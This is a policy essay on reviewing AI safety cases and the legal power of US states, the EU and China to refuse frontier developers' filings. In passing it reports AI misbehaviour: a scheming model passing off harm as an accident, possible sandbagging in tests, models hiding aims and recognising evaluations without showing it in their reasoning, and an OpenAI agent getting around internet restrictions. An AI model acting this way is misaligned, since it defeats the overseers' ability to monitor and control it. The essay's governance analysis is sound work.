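- The case covered "internal deployment", but DeepMind didn't specify whether that meant DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Gmail. It also didn't specify which tools or memory the model would have.
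- DeepMind argued that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from doing severe harm. It labelled the support for this "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of analogy.
- The tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini did badly on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it would lack the same abilities in use. DeepMind hadn't ruled out deliberate underperformance.
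- DeepMind expected the case to hold for immediate successors within four months, but set no measurable condition for its expiry. Meanwhile the company would be working to improve planning and situational awareness, because customers want them.

The third point matters most, because the claim that severe harm requires great stealth depends on it. Barrett and colleagues answered it with two historical cases that involved no stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed bad code, sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Knight's loss is below the reviewers' own threshold of $1 billion, but the loss from the CrowdStrike update is well above it, and they need only one counter-example. DeepMind could reply that both were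 accidents and that its argument concerns scheming, but a scheming model could make the same kind of change and let everyone take it for an accident.

The reviewers also tried to weigh the evidence formally by asking how much more likely each result would be if the claim were true than if it were false. This was valuable because it made them look at the evidence from several angles, but the outputs weren't directly useful. An authority short of time could skip this exercise. Most of the problems had already come up when the team pooled its notes from the first individual readings, which is encouraging for a small office.

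Robin Bloomfield, one of the reviewers, helped develop Assurance 2.0, the review method the team used. The team's praise is therefore weaker evidence for the method than the defects the team found with it, which anyone can check in DeepMind's text. The reviewers called DeepMind's safety case unusually explicit by industry standards and attributed its gaps to the state of the field.

### What the public documents left open

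The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide whether to release Gemini or had only published it as research, because the paper, the framework and the model card were ambiguous. If it was only research, some of the criticism is misplaced, because it faults the case for not supporting a release decision it was never meant to support.

The reviewers also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had done the missing work, since a company may have a detailed hazard analysis and not publish it. They could conclude that the published case was too weak for a high-stakes decision, but they couldn't determine whether Gemini was safe to use inside Google or how closely anyone there was watching it. They spent part of their four person-months reconstructing material that the company might have been able to send in an afternoon.

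Barrett and colleagues' main recommendation on access is that a developer who withholds evidence should state that it exists, explain what part it plays in the argument, and where possible show it to trusted reviewers under controlled conditions. Reviewers should get more access when the decision is more critical. Barrett and colleagues also want developers to point out the weakest parts of their case, ideally after the reviewers have made up their own minds.

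An authority in regular contact with the developer can save much of this effort. The team says that with closer contact it could have quickly rejected the case on grounds it found very early, and asked for the missing material before going further.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, has had the kind of access the DeepMind reviewers lacked. It published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. The risk reports resemble safety cases because Anthropic uses a set of explicit claims to argue that catastrophic risk from its models is low.

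METR's private questions led Anthropic to revise parts of the first report. Before accepting Anthropic's argument, METR asked it to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training hadn't pushed the model to make its written reasoning look innocent. Anthropic first answered that any such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. No reader of the published text could have found this error. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) records that the list of problems fell from 17 minor and 6 significant to 9 minor and 3 significant during the process.

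METR still disagreed on an important point. It thought the model, Claude Opus 4, might hide bad aims and recognise tests by habit, without ever mentioning either in its written reasoning. But it considered this unlikely and accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low.

The same worry was central to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerned Claude Opus 4.6. METR classed issues as minor, significant if they made a claim more uncertain, or critical if they would change the conclusion. It found no critical issues. Anthropic revised its report after reading a first version of the review, and METR then dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. Anthropic also told METR privately that its test of hidden sabotage had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at such sabotage than reported. This slightly reassured METR about the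 model, but also made it expect more undetected faults in Anthropic's other experiments.

METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence on the limits of the model's abilities. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey in which 0 of 16 employees believed that Opus 4.6 could soon be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher. Five had initially answered that this was likely or already possible. Anthropic followed up only with those five, then counted all five as negative.

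METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the lowest answer employees could choose in this survey was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. The result would have looked the same if all 16 had thought the chance was 40%. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR expected Anthropic to correct its description of that response.

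In that review, METR agreed that the risk was very low but judged that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to establish it. METR based its agreement on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of the model automating a whole field of research. An authority should likewise judge separately whether the risk is low and whether the developer's evidence shows it. If the developer has to show that its model is safe, a case that doesn't show it needs more work, even if the reviewer believes the conclusion. A reviewer who sees the case before release also won't have months of public use to make up for missing evidence.

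METR also reviewed what Anthropic had removed from the public versions. It asked how much text was missing, whether the stated reason was right, whether secrecy was worth the loss of transparency, and whether the missing text affected any of METR's disagreements. The Opus 4.6 report had five redactions, of which Anthropic attributed four to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR found them broadly justified, though it thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. An authority could ask the same four questions about any public version of a filing.

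How much a review can settle depends on its terms, and METR's terms have varied. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes had only the internal report to work from, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it redacted nothing. The following month, METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which was based on much deeper access. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

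Deeper access made METR's published work harder to check. METR released a companion report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic's redactions covered some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended them on the grounds that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. That is a reasonable ground for withholding the details from the public, but not from an authority that can store them securely.

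### Have AI safety cases drifted from the original?

Engineers have used safety cases since 1965, when the British nuclear industry formally introduced them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that AI researchers have borrowed the name but left out much of the practice. Researchers justify safety cases for AI by pointing to their use in dangerous industries, but that record is relevant only if AI developers use them in roughly the same way.

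The biggest difference between AI safety cases and those in established practice is timing. Engineers in other industries start a safety case when they start the design and update it until they retire the system, recording the hazards they foresaw and what they changed as a result. AI safety cases mostly concern the decision to deploy a finished model. Feakins and colleagues write that an aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that tests are only one part of the argument. For AI, those decisions would include ones about training data, such as removing material on chemical weapons, and about whether to build a more capable type of model whose reasoning is harder to read.

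Critics also find faults in how safety cases are constructed. In one published template, a claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is enough. They fear "paper safety", in which the safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what everyone had already decided.

Buhl and colleagues, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, briefly discuss steps throughout a system's life, and Hilton and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute discuss development and risk assessment. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge both papers but find the treatment too thin. One could also respond that many publications on AI safety cases are sketches of a single argument and were not meant to be full cases.

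An engineer can calculate in advance how much stress a turbine blade will bear, but a developer often can't predict what a model will be able to do until it has trained the model. Safety cases for models therefore have to rely more on tests of the finished product. That excuses some of the emphasis on testing, but not leaving out the history of development. METR's most productive question to Anthropic in 2025 was about training, and it isn't obvious that any test of the finished model would have revealed the answer.

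A review should also cover what happens after release. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about that report, says that Anthropic disclosed a gap in one of its classifiers, the programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. The gap had lasted eleven months before the company noticed it, and Anthropic raised its earlier estimate of the risk of chemical and biological misuse. A reviewer who had approved an argument based on that classifier would have been wrong throughout that time. An authority should therefore ask how the developer will find out that a premise has stopped being true, and who must then tell the authority.

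### Complete on paper and wrong

One example of paper safety comes from the Royal Air Force. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the senior barrister who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that leaking fuel had most probably met a very hot air duct, a danger that had been present in the design for decades. The Nimrod's safety case, finished only the year before the accident, should have identified this danger but missed it.

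Haddon-Cave found that most of the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for about 30 years, so they were documenting a conclusion they already held. A long record is evidence of safety, but it is weak evidence about rare events. Thirty years without a particular kind of fire is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a rate of about one such fire every ten years. METR relied on similar evidence when it counted the weeks and months of public use in favour of Opus 4.6, although it said so openly and had other evidence too.

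The Ministry of Defence had also outsourced the drafting to BAE Systems, the manufacturer, which wrote most of the safety case with little input from the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. BAE left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified, but let its customer believe the job was finished. Barrett and colleagues recommend that an AI developer write its own safety case and take responsibility for it. That advice seems even more important now that a company can ask a model to write the first draft.

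Nobody checked the work properly. The ministry's team had hired the defence company QinetiQ as an independent adviser, but according to Haddon-Cave, QinetiQ endorsed the work without reading BAE's reports. A completeness check would probably have passed the Nimrod safety case, because the reports, the list of hazards and the endorsement all existed. A reviewer who picked a few hazards and checked whether each had been resolved would have had a good chance of finding some that were still open.

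Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", so that authors would start by looking for danger. Feakins and colleagues note that the Ministry of Defence rejected risk cases. But a reviewer can still get much of the benefit by writing a short counter-case, as the DeepMind team did. Anthropic's August report includes a section in which Claude reviews the company's risk assessment. This may well catch mistakes, but it does not replace a reviewer who is independent of the company.

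### Reviewing a sample

Few authorities could review every filing as thoroughly as the DeepMind team did. If ten developers each sent two safety cases a year, and each review took four person-months, reviewing them would occupy nearly seven people full time. Real filings may also be longer. Anthropic's August report is 186 pages long, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*.

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) reviews much longer documents by examining a sample. The operator of a nuclear site writes the safety case and remains responsible for it. The operator's own assessors, who are independent of the people who wrote it, check it first. ONR's inspectors then choose parts to examine in depth, concentrating on places where a failure would do the most harm, the design is new, or the argument depends on uncertain evidence. If they find a weakness, they can widen the sample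 or ask the operator whether it occurs elsewhere.

Which premises a reviewer checks matters more than how many. Suppose a safety case has 100 premises, and one contains a fatal mistake. A reviewer who checks 20 at random has a 20% chance of finding it. If the reviewer first works out which 20 premises the conclusion depends on, a fatal mistake is almost certain to be among them. So someone still has to read the whole argument once, for scope and logic, before anyone chooses which premises to check. Adding a few premises at random also keeps the developer from predicting which parts will go unchecked.

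A reviewer sampling DeepMind's case would sensibly have started with the claim that severe harm requires great stealth. A reviewer sampling the August report might start with whatever the four sub-claims about unknown misalignment have in common.

ONR also grades its concerns when it assesses a new reactor design. It raises a query when it needs clarification, an observation when it finds a possible shortfall that needs work, and an issue when a concern is serious enough to prevent acceptance. ONR publishes the observations and issues along with the company's plans for resolving them. AI authorities could copy the grades straight away, but they would need to take more care when publishing findings that describe exploitable weaknesses.

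Reviewing only a sample of a safety case is safer in the nuclear industry than it would be for AI today. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can assume that an independent reviewer has already checked the whole case, and the operator has a strong reason to fix any problems inspectors find because it needs ONR's permission to proceed. If an AI regulator can't rely on either, finding no problems in a sample is much weaker evidence about the parts it didn't read.

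## Can today's authorities refuse a filing on its substance?

No American state can hold back a frontier model until it accepts the developer's safety case, and neither can the European Union. China can, in practice. The others still have some power over a weak filing, but how much depends on what "refusing" means. The word covers four different acts:

- *Declining to receive* a document means treating it as if the developer had never sent it.
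- *Returning it as incomplete* means telling the developer what is missing, without judging the rest.
- *Declaring it inadequate* means finding, after a substantive review, that the content is false, insufficient or unconvincing.
- *Forbidding the activity* means ordering the developer not to release a model, or to withdraw it.

An authority can have one of these powers without the others. One authority could declare the toy safety case inadequate because most of the model's 200 failures might have been refusals, but still be unable to keep the model off the market. Another might be able to ban a dangerous model even if its developer's filing was flawless.

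### Turning away an incident report

An authority loses nothing by refusing a licence application, because the applicant can't go ahead without the licence. An incident report, though, concerns harm that has already happened or is still happening, so an authority that refuses the report only loses notice of that harm.

Suppose a state's web form rejects any report that doesn't explain why the incident qualifies under the law. At two in the morning, an engineer sees that a model has got into a hospital's network, but can't tell which of the law's four categories the incident fits. The office doesn't learn of the incident until after the company's lawyers meet the next afternoon. The office should accept whatever arrives, record the time and ask for the rest. If it returns a report for correction, it should keep a copy and act on the information it already has.

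State laws in California, New York and Illinois also leave the receiving authority no obvious room to decline an incident report, because it "shall review" the reports that developers submit. But acceptance doesn't mean that the developer has met its legal duty. If a developer sends a nearly blank form within 72 hours, the office has some notice, but the attorney general could still argue that the developer failed to report as the law requires.

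### California

California's section on incident reports, reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires Cal OES to collect, review and summarise them. It does not give Cal OES the power to reject a report or rule on a developer's safety. The state's attorney general enforces the law, according to the California Legislature's digest of the bill, and can ask a court for a penalty if a large developer fails to publish or send a compliant document, fails to report an incident, makes a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or breaks its own safety framework. All three states cap the penalty for a first violation at $1 million, according to DLA Piper (2026).

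A judge would therefore decide in a lawsuit whether a document is "compliant", and would have little to measure it against. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, an earlier version of the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for developers' safety plans and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. The final act lists more topics but still sets no limit on the risk a developer may take.

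The attorney general has a better chance against a developer that didn't follow its own framework. If a company promises to have outsiders test every model and then skips the test, the breach is easy to state and prove. Skipping the test isn't a breach if the company never promised it, so developers have a reason to promise little.

### New York

New York plans to examine the quality of the frameworks, since a new research centre at Binghamton University will help the state's office, DIGIT, review them, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. But the act doesn't specify what happens if reviewers find a framework weak. DIGIT can tell the developer, refer the matter to the attorney general, or recommend a change in the law. The attorney general can then sue for a penalty, up to a maximum of $3 million for a repeated violation. A dedicated unit, announced on 17 November 2026, will lead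 enforcement, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026).

A court in New York could examine a framework's content slightly more closely than one in California. New York's act, as the State Senate publishes it, requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each of ten topics. California and Illinois require only a description of how the developer "approaches" them. The table applies both wordings to three invented frameworks.

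| What the framework contains | California and Illinois | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing on how the developer protects unreleased model weights | Not compliant | Not compliant |
| One vague sentence on every topic | Arguably compliant | Probably not compliant |
| A detailed policy of releasing any model unless it will more likely than not help someone build a biological weapon | Probably compliant | Probably compliant |

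Although the last framework is reckless, it describes the developer's approach in full detail, and none of the three laws clearly lets an authority reject it.

DIGIT may be able to close part of this gap through its rulemaking power, which Davis Wright Tremaine calls broad. It may adopt rules to implement the act, and may consider requiring more information, including what a developer learned after an incident. It could also require developers to send it their frameworks, which for now they only have to publish. A rule defining "in detail" would probably be within its authority too, but a rule setting a maximum acceptable risk is much more doubtful.

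The history of the act counts against such a rule. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from deploying models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul objected that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", and the final text dropped the ban. In May 2026, Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced a bill that would require the office to set minimum standards for frameworks, to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk. The bill went to committee, according to LegiList's *S 10456* (2026). Legislators sometimes propose a law to confirm a power an agency already has, but the bill suggests that its sponsor, at least, didn't want to rely on the existing text.

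New York's highest court struck down a similar overreach by an agency in *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987). The state's public health council had banned smoking in many indoor places after legislators repeatedly failed to agree on a ban. The court held that the council had made a policy choice that belonged to the legislature, because it had balanced health against business interests without guidance from the statute. A developer would argue that DIGIT would be making the same kind of choice if it capped AI risk. DIGIT could reply that pursuing safety is part of its job under the act, but the means the act provides for this is mostly disclosure.

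New York's nearest equivalent to a licence is the disclosure statement. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without one. DIGIT prescribes the statement's form, and it must contain "all the information required by the office". Read literally, this would let DIGIT require a safety case in the statement and return any statement without one. A court would probably reject that reading, because everything the act then lists concerns the company's identity, owners and contacts. But DIGIT can plausibly return a statement that omits an owner, and then treat the developer as having no current statement on file.

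The direct penalty for operating without a statement is small. After notice and a hearing, DIGIT can charge $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. The attorney general might also be able to seek the larger penalties, since Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) counts the disclosure statement among the documents those penalties cover.

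The attorney general may also be able to obtain a ban. The RAISE Act leaves other legal remedies in place, and section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law lets the attorney general ask a court to stop a business from persistently breaking the law. A judge could conceivably order a developer to stop operating its model in New York until it filed a statement. But the order would be based on the missing statement and would end when the developer filed it. Hochul is considering a more direct power, an emergency mechanism for isolating or shutting down a model that is out of control, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026).

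### Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as enacted, largely follows the other two states' laws. Its penalties and its $1,000 daily charge for operating without a disclosure statement match New York's. Illinois developers must renew that statement every year. The Act's main provisions contain no power to reject a framework or stop a release on safety grounds. They also don't give the emergency agency the general power to make rules found in New York's law, so the agency has less room to define what a good framework contains.

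Illinois does better on one point. Developers there send incident reports simultaneously to the emergency agency and to the attorney general, who can sue, and both must review them. In the other two states, the people who can sue see a report only if an official at the receiving office recognises a possible violation and passes it on.

The duty to publish a framework starts on 1 January 2028, a year after the duty to file a disclosure statement. During 2027 the attorney general can sue over a missing incident report or a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, but not over a weak framework.

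### The European Union

The AI Office doesn't approve general-purpose models before release, but once a model is on the market, the European Commission can do far more than an American state. JD Supra's *The EU AI Act* explains that the Commission alone enforces the rules on these models, through the AI Office. The Commission's enforcement powers have applied since 2 August 2026.

Suppose a developer submits a Model Report on the day it releases a model. The developer claims that the model can't break into company networks, but the AI Office suspects that the model failed the tests because it refused to try. The office could proceed as follows.

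1. *Ask.* Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand the transcripts. Its request has to give the legal basis, the purpose, the information it wants and a deadline, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*. The office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, which is a formal name for talking it over.
2. *Test.* If the answer is insufficient, Article 92 lets the office evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including its source code. It can also open an evaluation when its scientific panel issues an alert about systemic risk, as Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes.
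3. *Require changes.* If the tests show that the model can break into networks after all, Article 93 lets the Commission request safeguards. It can also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. *Fine.* Article 101 allows fines for breaking the act's rules on these models, and also for misleading answers, denied access or ignored requests, if the developer acted intentionally or negligently.

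The Commission can fine a developer that ignores a "request" under Article 93. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover, which would be $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion. That is 200 times the most that New York can seek for a repeated violation.

A weak Model Report isn't enough by itself to justify every measure the European Commission can take. Under *Article 93*, the Commission can ask a developer to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and legal representatives. Article 55, which contains the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk, isn't on that list. To demand safeguards against a systemic risk, the Commission needs an evaluation under Article 92 that has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It must therefore find evidence about the model as well as any gaps in the developer's argument, whereas a safety case starts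 from the assumption that the developer must show the model is safe.

The clause on restriction, withdrawal and recall has no such condition. The Commission only has to find the measure "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, this lets it ask for a recall without testing the model, even though it must test the model before asking for a better filter. EU law also requires measures to be proportionate, so a court would presumably expect strong evidence before upholding a recall.

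The code of practice doesn't add a power to reject a Model Report. It lets the AI Office ask for more samples of a test and judge whether a report is late in good faith. Its main force is indirect, because a signatory can point to the code as proof that it meets its duties under Article 55, and a report that falls short weakens that proof. Signatories can also lose goodwill. Christoph notes that the Commission has said it will place more trust in signatories and send other companies more requests for information.

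A developer can end a dispute by offering to reduce the risk. The Commission may then make the developer's promises legally binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. This could be the quickest way to improve a weak safety case, but the AI Office has to be sure the remedy will work before closing the matter.

All of this happens while customers are using the model. Christoph compares the office's position with early enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. None of the Commission's first proceedings under that law led to a fine within a year. The Commission can act faster in an emergency, but the usual pace is slow for models that developers replace every few months.

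### China

The Chinese rules call their procedure *bei'an*, or "filing", which means putting something on record with an authority, but in practice it works as permission. Article 17 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023) requires companies to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms if they offer the public a service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. A provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, examines the material and tests the model with questions before the national office decides. Companies wait for the decision before launching.

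The material includes the company's security assessment, its agreement with users, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. In February 2024, the national cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical document with pass marks for the assessment:

- In a hand-checked sample of at least 4,000 items of training data, at least 96% must be acceptable.
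- The model must answer at least 90% of a sample of 1,000 or more test questions acceptably.
- It must refuse at least 95% of the questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those that it should answer.

American and European law lacks fixed standards like these. But the standards mostly concern what a model says, including political content, discrimination and privacy. Tests against them would catch a chatbot that criticised the Communist Party far more reliably than one that could hack into a power station, so passing them doesn't show that a model is safe in the sense that a safety case requires.

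In practice, the regulator refuses filings on much broader grounds than the written rules give, which concern only completeness. The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, whose filing procedure the Interim Measures adopt, tell the regulator to accept complete material within 30 working days. If the material is incomplete, the regulator must refuse it and give reasons within the same period. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2024 that a company in Hangzhou had failed its first review without learning clearly why. The company asked others what they had done, adjusted its model and passed on the second attempt, after months. A developer that isn't told clearly why it failed can learn how to satisfy the examiners without finding out what made its model unsafe.

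### Which law allows which act

The table covers documents from frontier developers. For China, it covers the filing of public generative AI services.

| Jurisdiction | Decline to receive | Return as incomplete | Declare inadequate | Forbid the activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | No, for incident reports | No stated power | Only a court, if the attorney general sues over a document that isn't compliant | No stated power |
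| New York | No, for incident reports | Arguably, for the disclosure statement | DIGIT can criticise, but only a court can impose the larger penalties | Only for lack of a disclosure statement |
| Illinois | No, for incident reports | Arguably, for the disclosure statement | As in California | Only for lack of a disclosure statement |
| EU | No stated power | The Commission can demand what is missing | Yes, by finding a breach of the act | Yes, after release |
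| China | No stated power | Yes | Yes, in practice | Yes, before release |

### Reasons, hearings and courts

If an authority finds a filing inadequate and the finding has legal consequences, the authority must be able to defend it in court. In the EU, it must also state its grounds. The AI Act gives model developers the procedural rights in the EU's general product rules, under which a company normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the authority takes a measure. The authority can skip this step if the matter is too urgent. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must also send the developer its preliminary findings and hear the developer's reply.

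The developer can then go to the EU's courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. Judges allow the Commission some latitude on complex technical questions, but the Court of Justice held in *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, that they must still check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, includes everything relevant, and can support the conclusion. The AI Office would have to answer these questions about its own review, and they are close to the ones a good reviewer asks about a safety case.

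An authority can give good reasons for a finding only if it has a standard to apply. If DIGIT told a developer that its framework was "not rigorous enough", the developer could fairly ask which part of the act required more rigour, and a judge might find the criticism arbitrary. DIGIT would have a much stronger case if it wrote that the framework left out something the act requires, such as a description of how the company reviews its safeguards before deploying a model. Authorities with few written standards will therefore tend to cite missing content, even when they are more worried about what the developer wrote.

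### Free speech in the United States

A US state that judges a developer's risk assessment also has to consider the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. Courts are fairly lenient when a state requires companies to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what they sell, but much stricter when it requires them to state opinions.

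In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the social media company X challenged a California law that required large platforms to tell the attorney general whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The state could seek penalties for reports that omitted or misrepresented material information. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment because they compelled companies to give their views on controversial subjects. California later settled and agreed not to enforce them.

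The same court's ruling in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024) is more relevant to AI filings. It concerned a California law that required online businesses to assess whether their services could expose children to harmful material, plan how to reduce the risk, and give the assessment to the attorney general on request. The court held that this requirement was probably unconstitutional too. A frontier developer could argue that by requiring it to assess catastrophic risk, a state is also demanding an opinion, and that a penalty for a poor assessment punishes it for having the wrong opinion.

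The argument is weaker for AI. In both cases the court was worried that the state was using reports to influence which lawful speech the platforms allowed. A report on whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent describes what a product can do, and governments have long required drug and car makers to report their products' dangers. Incident reports are even less open to this challenge, since they mostly consist of a date and a description of events. A regulator would be most open to challenge if it found that an honest assessment had reached the wrong conclusion about an uncertain risk. All three state acts partly avoid this problem, since they don't penalise a statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances.

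No court has settled how these principles apply to the AI laws, and the Ninth Circuit's rulings don't bind courts in New York or Illinois. Federal lawsuits may lead courts to decide the question. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, including on First Amendment grounds, according to Mondaq's *New York Laws "RAISE" The Bar In Addressing AI Safety*.

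A state could avoid some of the difficulty by regulating the model instead of the document. A ban on releasing a model that fails a defined safety test doesn't require the developer to hold or express any view, though developers might argue that a model's output is protected speech. So a ban, the most drastic of the four acts, might in this respect be easier to defend than a finding that a developer's argument is poor.

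Informal criticism also has limits. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), a gun-rights group alleged that the head of New York's Department of Financial Services had used her power over insurers to make them drop the group as a client. The Supreme Court unanimously allowed the claim to proceed, holding that officials may criticise views they dislike but may not coerce others into punishing or suppressing them. DIGIT, which is part of the same department, can tell a developer that its published framework is weak, but it shouldn't hint that rewriting the framework would end an unrelated investigation.

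## Should authorities have the power to refuse?

Most authorities that receive filings from AI developers can criticise a weak argument but can't delay the model it concerns. People hold roughly four positions on whether that should change. To see how they differ, suppose a reviewer of the toy safety case finds that most of M's 200 failed attacks were refusals.

| Position | What the authority does about it | Can the developer sell M meanwhile? |
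|---|---|---|
| Disclosure without judgement | Keeps the filing as evidence for future laws | Yes |
| Review with published comments | Tells the public what it found | Yes |
| Acceptance of a safety case | Waits until the developer repeats the attempts or narrows its claim | No |
| Approval on the model of medicines | Requires, from the start, a test with refusals switched off, and judges the result | No |

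Acceptance and approval both make the developer wait. To gain acceptance, the developer has to convince the regulator with an argument of its own choosing, while to gain approval it has to meet requirements the regulator has set.

### Disclosure without judgement

After vetoing California's 2024 AI bill, Governor Newsom convened a working group of experts, which recommended in June 2025 that the state begin with transparency. The Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report takes the same approach, which it calls "trust but verify". Ziosi and colleagues argue that lawmakers may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, but leave the public exposed if they wait. Disclosure gives lawmakers evidence while they decide what further rules to make.

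Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a similar account of why his company supported the state laws. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he recalls that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic thought AI might one day help people make biological weapons, but couldn't tell what form the risk would take or how best to test for it. A law written then would probably have demanded the wrong tests.

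This is an argument about when governments should go beyond requiring disclosure. Ziosi and colleagues write that California's law "should not be the final chapter", and they expect many governments to want to be confident in a model's testing before they allow its deployment. (Their support isn't independent of the working group's, since Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar helped lead the group and write the Carnegie report.) Amodei thinks disclosure alone is no longer enough. In June 2026 he wrote that the risks were now "clearly here", citing the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, and called for binding rules.

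### Review with published comments

If authorities can review a filing but not refuse it, they publish their assessment and rely on customers, investors and journalists to press the company to respond. No model has to wait for approval, and a mistaken review does limited damage. The best evidence for this approach is METR's reviews of Anthropic, which led the company to correct its risk reports even though METR couldn't block anything.

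But Anthropic had invited METR in. A company that ignores critics could ignore a published comment too, especially if customers like the model.

The American federal government takes nearly the opposite approach, with a review but no comments. An executive order of June 2026 asked developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The review standards are secret, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and neither side has to publish the results or even disclose that a review took place. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, has asked the White House to publish the framework. Until it does, outsiders can't tell how hard the tests are.

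### Acceptance of a safety case

If a regulator must accept a safety case before release, the developer's burden of proof becomes a legal requirement, so M would stay off the market until the developer had dealt with the refusals.

Developers have proposed something similar for themselves. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that a company should have to produce structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier run of *reinforcement learning*, the stage in which a model learns from scores on tasks. OpenAI had just paused training because an agent got around its internet restrictions to query a public chatbot. None of the laws described so far requires a safety document before training can proceed.

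The procedure has several steps, according to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn:

1. The training team documents how it will discourage bad behaviour, contain the model and monitor it.
2. Somebody from another team writes a dissent report that looks for holes, and the training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case. Each of them can veto the run.
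4. The run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. If a new problem might invalidate the case, the company needs a plan ready for pausing every affected run.

This is a real power to refuse, but everyone who holds it works for OpenAI, so a chief scientist who vetoes a run delays their own company's product. OpenAI also concedes that safety cases for AI can't yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, and calls them an "aspirational north star".

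The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also described a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before its release. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, went further and proposed that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before going beyond successive capability thresholds. It doesn't say who would decide whether the safeguards are sufficient. One candidate is a standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up by early 2027, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, but it would be judging its own founders.

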